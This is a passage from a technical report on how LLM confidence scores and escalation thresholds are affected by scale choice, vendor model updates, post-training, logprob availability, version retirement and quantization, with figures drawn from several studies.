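Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.91 increases the escalation rate by 36 percentage points, while raising it from 0.86 to 0.90 or from 0.91 to 0.95 has no effect. Only four of the 20 steps of 0.01 between 0.80 and 1.00 change the rate. Code that accepts only scores above 0.90 likewise escalates 36 more of the 100 answers than code that accepts scores of at least 0.90.

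### Does a different scale help?

Dai and Wang also tried other scales and got the best results with 0 to 20. They measured metacognitive efficiency, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how well it does the task. A value of 1 means the confidence score captures all the available information. Averaged over the six models and a seventh, smaller one, efficiency was 0.70 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.82 on 0 to 20 and 0.76 on 0 to 100. The 0 to 20 scale beat the 0 to 100 scale for every model. It also reduced ECE for all six main models, for example from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2.

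Part of the gain in efficiency may come from how it was measured. Confidence counted as high above a cut-off of 0.90 or 0.95, and those cut-offs fall differently on each scale. On the 0 to 5 scale, only a 5 counts as high.

The reduction in bunching is easier to interpret. On MMLU, the share of GPT-5.2's scores that were multiples of five fell from 94.2% to 61.3%. The entropy of its scores rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits, equivalent to going from about three equally common values to about seven. This gives a developer more places to put a threshold, but the threshold has to be tuned again because a model that used to write 90 will not necessarily write 18 out of 20.

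Unusual scales did worse. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models kept their scores near the top, and efficiency fell for all six. On a scale from 3 to 38, which contains few familiar round numbers, Qwen3-30B gave scores well outside the permitted range in 21.2% of responses. Dai and Wang suggest that models favour round numbers because they are common in training text. In two open models, multiples of five received more than 92% of the probability among the top candidate scores on the 0 to 100 scale, but less than 70% on the 0 to 20 scale.

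### Which score is steadier?

Stated confidence is probably steadier than a logprob score for most individual answers, because rounding errors that slightly change every logprob will usually leave the model writing the same "90". But if 90 and 95 are almost equally likely, the same tiny error can move the stated score by five points. Sampling at a temperature above 0 adds more variation.

The direct evidence on repeated ratings is mixed. When Kim and Kang gave models their own answers back to rate, stated confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any combination of model and dataset. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) collected two ratings of the same question and answer and found a correlation of only 0.63. Bunching may explain some of the difference, since a few changed ratings can greatly lower the correlation when most of the others share the same value.

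Token confidence gives a steadier escalation rate than stated confidence. Its scores are spread out, so a small shift moves only a few answers across the threshold. In the earlier example, a typical change of 0.011 moved the escalation rate by about half a percentage point. In the stated-confidence example, with a threshold of 0.90, the rate would rise by 36 percentage points if the model began writing 85 wherever it used to write 90.

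## What does a vendor's model update do to the scores?

A model update can shift confidence scores much more than the rounding differences between one request and the next. It can also make the scores uninformative, as Variance, a content moderation company, reported in *Alignment is not free* (2025). With GPT-4o, logprobs had helped the company find false positives, harmless posts that the model had labelled as violations. The signal disappeared when the company moved to GPT-4.1 mini, and three attempts to recover it failed.

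Variance blamed alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful output, but this is one company's account and the cause is uncertain. On Hacker News, the post's author called the explanation "more of a hunch" and wondered whether anyone could reproduce the result. One reader objected that OpenAI had aligned its earlier models too, and that the post also mentioned distillation as a possible cause. Variance had also switched to a smaller model, which may have mattered as much as any change in training.

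### Why post-training can concentrate probability

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, usually by showing it good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then rewarding the kinds of answers that people or other models rate highly. These rewards can push the model's probabilities toward 0 and 1, undoing some of the calibration that pre-training encourages.

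Suppose a question has two possible answers, and on questions like it the first answer is right 70% of the time. The penalty in pre-training is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives the first answer a probability of p, the average penalty is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

Suppose one of two possible answers is right 70% of the time, and the model gives that answer with probability p. The average log loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61. Overconfidence raises it, to 0.93 at p = 0.95. If post-training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. The model then does best by always giving the likelier answer, and its probability no longer shows how likely that answer is to be right.

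Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which keeps the probability below 1. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best new probability p′ follows from a standard formula:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) + (difference in average reward) / β

In the example, the two answers' average rewards are 0.7 and 0.3, a difference of 0.4. With β = 0.2, the probability rises from 0.70 to 0.945. The same calculation for other starting points gives:

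| Chance of being right, and score before post-training | Score after post-training |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.803 |
| 0.70 | 0.945 |
| 0.80 | 0.988 |
| 0.90 | 0.998 |

A threshold of 0.80 used to accept only answers with at least an 80% chance of being right. It now accepts answers with a 60% chance. The scores still rank the answers in the same order, so raising the threshold to 0.988 would restore the 80% minimum. Real post-training also rewards qualities such as tone and helpfulness, so it may change the order too.

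OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU before and after post-training, using the probability of each answer option as the confidence score. The pre-trained model was highly calibrated, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, so an accuracy test would have missed the loss of calibration.

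Later work suggests that the reward stage harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the pre-trained model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the calculation above, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of penalty as pre-training and DPO does not.

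The errors can be large. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 25.2% on medical exam questions for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and an ECE of 21.2% for GPT-4o in another test. The GPT-4o result somewhat weakens Variance's explanation, because the company's signal had worked on GPT-4o. The signal seems to have lost discrimination, which the GPT-4 calibration plots do not measure.

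Post-training can improve confidence scores. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared Qwen3 models before and after post-training and found lower ECE and higher AUROC afterwards. The result held across model sizes and for three ways of measuring confidence. The effect probably depends on the training recipe, so a deployer who knows only that a vendor has retrained a model cannot predict whether its scores will get better or worse.

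The same confidence score can also correspond to very different accuracy in successive models from one vendor. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. A deployer who tuned a threshold on GPT-4 and then moved to GPT-3.5 to save money would have seen the error rate at that score rise from 7% to 45%.

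### Three updates to a judge

The most detailed measurements of version updates are of judges, the models that grade other work. Judge scores resemble confidence scores in that programs compare both with a cut-off, and a judge writes out its score much as a model writes out its stated confidence. But a judge grades someone else's work, which stays fixed when the judge changes. When a model scores its own answers, an update changes the answers too, so a score may rise because the answer has improved.

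Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open models grade 348 research proposals. They kept the proposals, the prompt and the exact weights of each version fixed. Forty-eight of the proposals were anchors, a test set that included deliberately chosen clean and flawed examples. The other 300 formed the pool, though some Qwen and Gemma comparisons used only 220 of them. The table gives shifts in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the scores spread.

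| Update | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Share of the top 30% that changed | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.11 SD stricter | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 SD more lenient | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Qwen became more lenient by about 0.3 SD on both sets. Gemma's average shift is uncertain, since the pool result is compatible with no shift. The new Gemma was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of the proposals but 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third. These changes partly cancel out in the average, and no single adjustment could correct both. Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score, which makes its average nearly meaningless.

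The turnover in the top 30% shows how an update would change which items pass a gate that accepts a fixed share. Some of this turnover is sampling noise, because the judges ran at a temperature of 0.6. Zhang and Yang measured the noise by grading the pool a second time with each version. Changing the version added 12 percentage points of turnover beyond this noise for Qwen, 14 for Mistral and 35 for Gemma, even though Gemma's update had the smallest average shift.

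Mistral's problem seems to be in the last step, where the model turns its assessment into a number. When Zhang and Yang asked only for a list of defects, the new version, unlike the old one, found more in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in the scores. The new version also separated good from bad in a test with 48 code reviews. Another customer's good experience with an update is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a different task.

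Zhang and Yang then tested two model changes through vendors' APIs. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 SD on the anchors and 0.73 SD on the pool. Switching between the two versions moved 12.5% of the anchors and 33% of the pool across the cut-off. DeepSeek's pro model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its flash model on the anchors, though pro is a higher tier rather than a newer version. These results contradict the common assumption that newer judges are stricter.

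### Five updates to an essay grader

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that scores shifted with every version change examined. Twelve models, including five pairs of older and newer models, graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

| Update | Average change in score | Agreement with human scores |
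|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | No clear change |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much stricter in the next, so the direction of one shift does not predict the direction of the next. Sonnet 4.5 scored essays 56 points below the human scores on average, and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. If those gaps were the same for every essay, one with a human score of 700 would get 644 from the first model and 511 from the second. With a pass mark of 600, that essay would pass before the update and fail after it.

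Sampling noise does not explain such shifts. For the 11 models that Sunkavalli also ran at temperature 0, the average score moved by at most 9 points. But all the models ran on Amazon's Bedrock service, so the differences could reflect changes in the serving software as well as the weights.

Agreement with human graders changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would shift the scores but leave agreement the same. A developer who rechecked agreement after an update would therefore often have noticed a difference. But Nova's agreement improved while its scores rose by 125 points. A developer who saw only the better agreement would have had good reason to deploy the new model, and might well have kept the old pass mark.

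### The cost of a borrowed threshold

These judge studies measure how scores move, while *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) measures what happens when a gate has the wrong threshold. The paper's assistant listens to a conversation and occasionally offers its user a short hint, such as a forgotten name. At each pause, a small model gives the probability that a hint is needed, and the system offers one if that probability reaches a threshold.

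Talukder and Haque tested six such gates on 28,058 pauses, about 12% of which needed a hint. For each gate, they found the threshold that gave false alarms on 2% of the pauses that didn't need one. The table also gives each gate's F1 score at its own tuned threshold. F1 combines the share of needed hints that the gate gives with the share of its hints that were needed. A perfect score is 1.

| Gate | F1 at its own tuned threshold | Threshold for 2% false alarms |
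|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.811 | 0.640 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.800 | 0.680 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.780 | 0.725 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.760 | 0.355 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.721 | 0.205 |

The models' thresholds differ more than threefold, but their F1 scores barely reflect this. SmolLM2 and Gemma-3-1B are only two F1 points apart, but one needs a threshold about twice the other's. In the worst case, Gemma-3-270M lost 28.0 F1 points when run at another model's threshold.

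Swapping in the other direction, from Gemma-3-270M to SmolLM2, would show users far too many hints if the threshold stayed at 0.205. SmolLM2 already raises false alarms on 10% of the pauses at a threshold of 0.370, so it would raise even more at 0.205. In this test, that would mean over 2,470 false alarms, compared with about 494 at the intended rate.

These are different models, not successive versions of one. The result shows how much harm a threshold tuned on another model can do, but a typical update within one model family may well do less. The result applies more directly to a deployer who replaces the cheap model in a cascade with one from another vendor.

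### Does the ranking survive an update?

A new threshold cannot fix a damaged ranking, but the evidence on rankings is more encouraging, at least for multiple-choice questions. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied five updates within open model families, such as Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They looked for regressions, meaning questions that the old version answered correctly and the new version got wrong.

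They first took only the questions that the old version had answered correctly. On MMLU-Pro, a harder variant of MMLU, the new version's confidence separated its errors from its right answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 across the five updates. That is close to the 0.857 of Claude Haiku 4.5, the best small model in Burleigh's marking study.

When Sheng and Lu included the questions that the old version had got wrong, the range fell to 0.59–0.63, but the task was now different. The score had to separate regressions from everything else, including questions that both versions got wrong. A low score on those questions counted as a mistake, even though a gate should give them low scores. The lower range therefore has little bearing on whether a gate can find errors, though it matters to someone who wants to find regressions without labelled answers.

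Confidence was a weaker guide on other tasks, even among questions that the old version had answered correctly:

| Task | AUROC of the new version's confidence |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.82–0.85 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62–0.78 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 0.57–0.68 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.61–0.81 |
| MBPP (code) | 0.62–0.81 |

The HumanEval figures are rough because each update produced only 10 to 17 regressions on that test. Sheng and Lu suggest that confidence works best when correctness depends on a single choice. A program can look fluent and score highly throughout but fail because of one line.

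On MMLU-Pro, the old version's low confidence also predicted regressions, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84. The old gate would therefore have escalated many of the questions that the update broke, which limits how many of the new errors are on questions the old version used to answer directly.

These results don't show that an old threshold still works, because AUROC doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. A deployer who updates a multiple-choice classifier can reasonably expect a retuned threshold to work, but that assumption is less safe for code, hard mathematics and open-ended grading. The study covered only small open models with any reasoning mode switched off, so its results may not apply to the larger reasoning models that vendors now sell.

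### Which vendors return logprobs

Developers can retune a threshold on token confidence only if the new model returns logprobs, and many of the newest models do not. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not support them, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Developers could get logprobs from some earlier models by turning reasoning off, but Astra does not let them turn it off.

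In spring 2026, developers in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested several models and obtained logprobs from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. An article that the technology publisher O'Reilly reprinted from a newsletter is therefore too broad in stating that OpenAI provides no logprobs for GPT-5 models. But access was unreliable, and the developer who started the thread was getting server errors from GPT-5.2 on requests that had worked until a few days earlier.

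Another developer found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a logprob for the token they had written, but requests for two or more alternatives failed. A gate that uses the raw probability of the chosen label could keep running on these models, but one that rescales the probabilities of all the labels to add up to 1 could not. In the same tests, a request that set the number of alternatives but left out a second setting succeeded but returned no logprobs.

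Whether Google returns logprobs depends on the model and the interface. The O'Reilly article reports that Google returns them for up to 20 candidate tokens, but Google's forum reply confirmed that the Gemini 3.X models no longer return any. Google also lets developers call Gemini through software written for OpenAI's API. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin requested logprobs that way and got an error, and a forum reply confirmed that the service did not support them. Returning an error is safer than what Anthropic's equivalent service does, which is to ignore the request and return a normal answer.

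Anthropic has never provided logprobs, according to the O'Reilly article. The article suggests that vendors withhold them partly because logprobs make it easier for competitors to distil a model. If so, access is unlikely to improve soon. Deployers who need token confidence can run an open-weight model themselves and read every probability.

### What a pinned version promises

A deployer can delay an update by requesting a pinned version, such as gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14, instead of an alias that always points to the current model. OpenAI replaced the model behind one such alias, chat-latest, in August, October and November 2026, so a deployer who tuned a threshold on it in July would have used that threshold with three new models by December. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

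A vendor can also change a model without changing its name. OpenAI's *Model release notes* describe an update to GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 that changed the style and quality of its responses in ChatGPT and the API. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how the models processed images and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The fix improved the models' results, but a threshold tuned during those three days would have been based on the faulty version.

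Pinning protects a threshold only until the vendor retires the version. OpenAI publishes the shutdown dates:

| Pinned version | Shutdown date | Time from version date to shutdown | Notice given | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months | 3 months | GPT-6 Luna |
| gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14 | January 14, 2027 | 21 months | 3 months | GPT-6 Luna |
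| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | 6 months | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 | April 1, 2027 | 16 months | 6 months | GPT-6 Sol |
| gpt-5.4-nano-2026-03-17 | April 1, 2027 | 12 months | 6 months | GPT-6 Luna |

OpenAI will shut down both models in the Variance case on the same day, along with any fine-tuned versions of them. A company that uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini as the first stage of a cascade will need a new first stage as well as a new threshold. It will not be able to start training one through OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning after January 6, 2027.

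OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini got three months, half the notice promised for generally available models. A deployer who had planned on six months to collect labelled examples and retune would have run out of time.

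Access can also end during a project. Claude Sonnet 4's provider restricted it as a legacy model after Sunkavalli had graded the Portuguese essays but before the grading of a second set in English. All 12 test requests Sunkavalli then sent to the model failed. A deployer in that position can no longer run the old and new models side by side and has to rely on scores it saved earlier.

Zhang and Yang caution that pinning a model in an API does not guarantee frozen weights, so a pinned version may change even before its shutdown. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old model and its replacement before switching, and to compare their outputs, speed and cost. Customers should compare the confidence scores too.

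## What do quantization and distillation do to the scores?

Deployers often quantize a model, or distil it into a smaller one, to make it cheaper to run. The new model usually gives similar answers, but the old threshold may no longer suit it. In tests on small open models, storing the weights in 4 bits usually changed average confidence by only a few percentage points, but confidence in individual answers changed much more. Standard distillation does not ensure that a threshold tuned on the larger model will suit the smaller one.

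### How rounding reaches the answer

The simplest kind of quantization, round-to-nearest, splits the weights into groups and sets evenly spaced levels between the smallest and largest weight in each group. With b bits there are 2^b levels, and the gap between them is

s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

Quantization then rounds each weight to the nearest level. If the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 0.7, the levels at 4 bits are 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. At 8 bits they are about 0.006 apart, and the same weight becomes 0.235. The largest possible error is 0.05 at 4 bits and 0.003 at 8 bits.

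Every logit depends on sums of thousands of products of these weights, so the logits change too. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) compared rounding with random noise in Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The noise had the same overall size as the 4-bit rounding errors. The five noisy copies disagreed with an 8-bit copy on 45% to 68% of answers, and the 4-bit copy disagreed with it on 51%. Rounding therefore seems to disturb a model much as random noise would.

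Whether a shift in the scores changes the answer depends on how close the top two options were. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, state the condition in terms of the margin γ, the gap between the top two options' scores before the model converts them to probabilities. The runner-up overtakes the top option if its score rises by more than γ relative to the top option's. No other option can overtake the top one if no score moves by more than γ/2.

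Suppose two options score 5.00 and 4.70, so the margin is 0.30 and the first has a probability of 0.574. If rounding lowers the first score by 0.10 and raises the second by 0.25, they become 4.90 and 4.95, and the model now picks the second option with a probability of 0.512. If the original margin had been 3, the same errors would have left the first option ahead by 2.65.

So if no score moves by more than η, the share of answers that change is at most the share of questions with a margin of 2η or less. Accuracy can stay level while many answers change, because some right answers become wrong and some wrong ones become right. Khan and T found this on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The table compares each copy's answers with those of the 8-bit copy.

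| Precision | Qwen3-0.6B: accuracy | Qwen3-0.6B: answers changed | Qwen3-1.7B: accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 49.5% | | 67.5% | |
| 6 bits | 49.8% | 15.8% | 67.6% | 9.8% |
| 5 bits | 47.3% | 32.4% | 65.1% | 18.5% |
| 4 bits | 39.6% | 44.0% | 60.8% | 27.8% |

Even the 8-bit copy of the smaller model gave a different answer from the 16-bit original on 5.0% of questions, although its accuracy was only 0.1 points lower. The 4-bit row uses smaller groups of weights, which reduce the damage. When the 4-bit copy of the smaller model used the same group size as the other rows, its accuracy fell to 36.8%.

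Commonly used methods do less harm than this. GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error, using sample text to determine which errors matter. (Papers call this text calibration data, but it is not the labelled calibration set used to tune a threshold.) NF4 rounds each weight to one of 16 unevenly spaced levels. Yang and colleagues tested both methods at 4 bits on eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On six multiple-choice datasets, NF4 changed about 14% of answers and a typical GPTQ version changed about 16%.

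### A gate's fragile scores are near its threshold

Many of the changed answers do little harm in a cascade because they tend to have small margins and therefore low confidence, so the gate would have escalated them anyway. If the threshold is 0.80, small changes to scores near 0.80 matter more because they can change whether the gate accepts an answer.

The margin condition extends to this case. If no option's score moves by more than η, the log-odds of a given answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), move by at most 2η, however many options there are. A confidence threshold of 0.80 corresponds to log-odds of 1.386. With η = 0.1, only answers with old log-odds between 1.186 and 1.586, or old confidence between 0.766 and 0.830, can cross it.

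The earlier worked example had 10,000 invented questions, of which the gate escalated 3,000. About 405 of the escalated answers scored above 0.766, and about 602 of the accepted ones scored below 0.830. The escalation rate would fall from 30% to 26% if every error raised confidence by the maximum amount, and rise to 36% if every error lowered it by that amount. Random errors would move answers across the threshold in both directions, so the rate would change much less. How much quantization changes the escalation rate therefore depends on whether it moves scores in a consistent direction.

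### What happens to average confidence

Proskurina, Brun and colleagues were the first to look for such a shift, in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (2024). They used GPTQ to quantize several older open models to 4 bits. The table shows their HellaSwag results for four models with about 7 billion parameters each. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text.

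| Model | Average confidence in the chosen answer | Average confidence in the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 96.3% before, 96.3% after | 46.2% before, 45.2% after |
| OPT | 96.5% before, 96.5% after | 50.4% before, 49.8% after |
| Mistral | 96.9% before, 96.9% after | 61.1% before, 59.7% after |
| LLaMA | 96.8% before, 96.5% after | 56.8% before, 53.7% after |

Average confidence in the chosen answer barely moved, but confidence in the true answer fell significantly for all four models. This can happen if a model shifts probability from the right answer to a wrong one while the probability of its chosen answer stays about the same. LLaMA's calibration error on this test rose by about a tenth.

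Even before quantization, a threshold on these scores would have done a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones. BLOOM's average confidence was 95.6% when it was wrong, and its accuracy implies an average of about 97% when it was right. With scores so close together, a steady average is weak evidence of how a useful threshold would perform.

Proskurina and colleagues also found that quantization changed confidence most on questions where the original model had been unsure. Part of this is arithmetic, because a small change in log-odds changes a probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. If the log-odds rise by 0.1, a score of 0.50 rises by about 2.5 points, 0.80 by 1.6 points and 0.95 by 0.5 points. Scores near 0.50 would therefore move most even if quantization shifted the log-odds equally on every question.

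Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, tested newer models at 8 and 4 bits on five datasets and again found that average confidence usually changed little, though it tended to be slightly lower at 4 bits. But the 4-bit Llama-2-7B lost 13% of its confidence on a test of toxic comments and 11% on questions about everyday physics. Mistral-7B lost 10% on HellaSwag, and Qwen-7B lost 6% on film reviews.

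Quantization did not change calibration error in a consistent direction. At 4 bits, Llama-2-7B became better calibrated on some tasks and worse on others. The Qwen models' calibration stayed the same or got worse, while Mistral's tended to improve. Singh and Sajjad conclude that none of these changes is drastic enough to discourage the use of quantization. That seems fair about the models, but it doesn't extend to a fixed threshold, because a gate whose scores fall by 10% may escalate far more questions. A deployer also cannot tell beforehand whether their task will be one of the exceptions.

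The quantization method matters as well as the number of bits. Yang and colleagues report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers. On the six multiple-choice datasets:

| Version | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 72.3% | 84.2% | 70.7% |
| 4-bit NF4 | 69.5% | 83.5% | 71.0% |
| 4-bit GPTQ, question-and-answer sample text | 68.8% | 80.6% | 68.2% |

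NF4 and GPTQ each produced 4-bit versions of the same models. NF4 left confidence almost unchanged while accuracy fell by about 3 points, so answers with a given score were slightly less likely to be right. GPTQ lowered confidence on right and wrong answers alike. With the same threshold, the NF4 versions would probably let through more errors, while the GPTQ versions would probably escalate more questions.

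Averaging also hid larger shifts in individual predictions. Across all nine datasets in the study, NF4's mean confidence shift was 0.019, but the gap between the top two probabilities changed by 0.138 on average.

### Does the ranking survive?

Quantization also slightly narrowed the confidence gap between right and wrong answers. Average confidence was 13.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones in the full-precision models, and 12.5 points higher in both 4-bit versions. This suggests a small loss of discrimination, though the difference between two averages does not determine AUROC.

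Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, asked whether quantization changes the subject areas in which a model's confidence is most reliable. This matters to a deployer who has tested a gate by subject and found, for example, that it works better on history than on science. Cacioli ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and at about 5 bits per weight, with the mean logprob as the confidence score.

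| Subject | AUROC at about 5 bits | AUROC at 16 bits | Efficiency at about 5 bits | Efficiency at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.710 | 0.680 | 0.61 | 1.54 |
| History | 0.669 | 0.672 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Geography | 0.629 | 0.668 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| Science | 0.619 | 0.643 | 1.35 | 1.44 |

The subjects ranked in the same order by AUROC in both formats. Their order by metacognitive efficiency, the measure Dai and Wang used to compare confidence scales, changed substantially, with Arts moving from last at 5 bits to first at 16 bits. Cacioli attributes this to the measure's denominator, an estimate of how well the model does the task, which changed unevenly across subjects.

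A gate depends on how well the scores rank answers, so the AUROC result is more relevant. It is fairly reassuring, but the evidence is weak. Four subjects can appear in only 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings would match about 4% of the time, and history and geography were almost tied at 16 bits. Cacioli also sampled the answers at a temperature of 1, so chance probably accounts for some of the changes in efficiency. The study began as a different experiment, in which Cacioli chose science for extra training based on low-precision efficiency scores, then tested the results at 16 bits, where science was already doing well. None of the predicted improvements appeared.

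Khan and T tried to detect errors using the disagreements between precisions, but this added little to the information in the model's own confidence. They ran each question through an 8-bit copy and a 6-bit copy of the same model, and treated a low 6-bit probability for the 8-bit answer as a sign of error. On Qwen3-0.6B, this gave an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.682 for the entropy of the 8-bit probabilities, which needs no second run. Combining the two kinds of score raised AUROC to 0.691. On the larger model, the extra run gave no clear benefit on the test questions.

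### When the developer refits the threshold

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tuned a new threshold at each precision. Their models answered school science questions from ARC-Challenge and could decline any question. The aim was to answer as many questions as possible while keeping the error rate among accepted answers at or below 10%.

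For each candidate threshold, Salem and colleagues counted the errors among the calibration answers it would accept and computed a 95% confidence upper limit on the true error rate. They chose the most permissive threshold whose upper limit was at most 10%. They repeated this procedure 500 times, each time randomly dividing the 1,172 questions into a calibration half and a test half.

| Model | Precision | Accuracy on all questions | Share answered | Accepted-answer error rate | Trials above 10% error |
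|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 bits | 87.4% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 bits | 84.6% | 75.6% | 6.9% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 bits | 82.4% | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 bits | 79.3% | 61.8% | 6.5% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16 bits | 77.7% | 29.4% | 5.4% | 9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 bits | 74.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 15% |

The average error rate stayed within the budget at both precisions and at 8 bits. More than 5% of trials exceeded 10% error, missing the method's target, but this also happened at 16 bits. Quantization mainly reduced the number of questions the models could answer. The share Gemma could answer fell from 29.4% to 5.8%, although its overall accuracy fell by less than 4 points.

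After 4-bit quantization, Gemma must have made more errors among its most confident answers, because its scores ranked answers less well, its accuracy fell, or both. Salem and colleagues explain the result by saying that quantization made Gemma's scores more uncertain and pushed more questions past the cut-off. That can't be the whole explanation, because they refitted the cut-off. If all the scores had only shifted and the answers had stayed the same, the new cut-off would have accepted the same questions as before.

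The selection rule then makes the damage worse. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 10% requires a threshold that accepts at least 29 calibration answers with no errors, or at least 46 with one error. Gemma answered 5.8% of the questions, which corresponds to about 34 of the 586 in each half. With so few answers, one or two more confident mistakes can leave no acceptable threshold, so the system may have answered nothing in many trials.

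In a cascade, quantization would raise Gemma's escalation rate from 70.6% to 94.2%. If the 16-bit model costs a tenth as much per question as the strong model, the cascade costs 0.10 + 0.706, or about 81% of the price of using the strong model alone. If quantization halves the small model's cost, the cascade costs 0.05 + 0.942, or about 99%, so nearly all the savings are lost.

None of this tests a threshold carried over unchanged from a 16-bit model to a 4-bit one. The error rates stayed within the budget because each threshold suited the model it was used with. Salem and colleagues advise developers to recalibrate from scratch whenever they change precision.

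Too few trials can exaggerate the effect of quantization. In an earlier version of the study with only 50 trials, the 8-bit Llama exceeded the error budget 24% of the time, three times as often as the 16-bit model. With 500 trials, it did so 11% of the time, close to the 16-bit model's 9%.

### When the threshold stays the same

Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets*, prove limits on how much harm keeping the old threshold can do in a related kind of system. The system returns the set of all candidate answers whose scores pass a threshold. Its coverage is the percentage of cases in which this set includes the right answer, and the target might be 90%. Scores are negative logarithms of probabilities, so a candidate passes if its score is low enough.

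Their first limit applies when a system tunes its threshold on exact scores and later receives rounded ones. If the scores come from a single model and the rounding levels are Δ apart, coverage falls by at most

f · Δ / √12

where f is the highest density of the right answer's scores, meaning how tightly they can crowd around any one value. With f = 1 and Δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 1.4 percentage points.

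This limit does not cover quantized weights. It requires rounding errors that average to zero and do not depend on the question. Dubey and Huo meet this requirement by adding a known random offset before rounding and subtracting it afterwards. The errors in quantized weights are fixed, so they can push many scores in the same direction and are not guaranteed to cancel.

The second limit allows the model itself to change. If the threshold gave 90% coverage with model A, then with model B it gives at least

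90% − ε_A − ε_B, where ε = f · (KL + √(2·KL))

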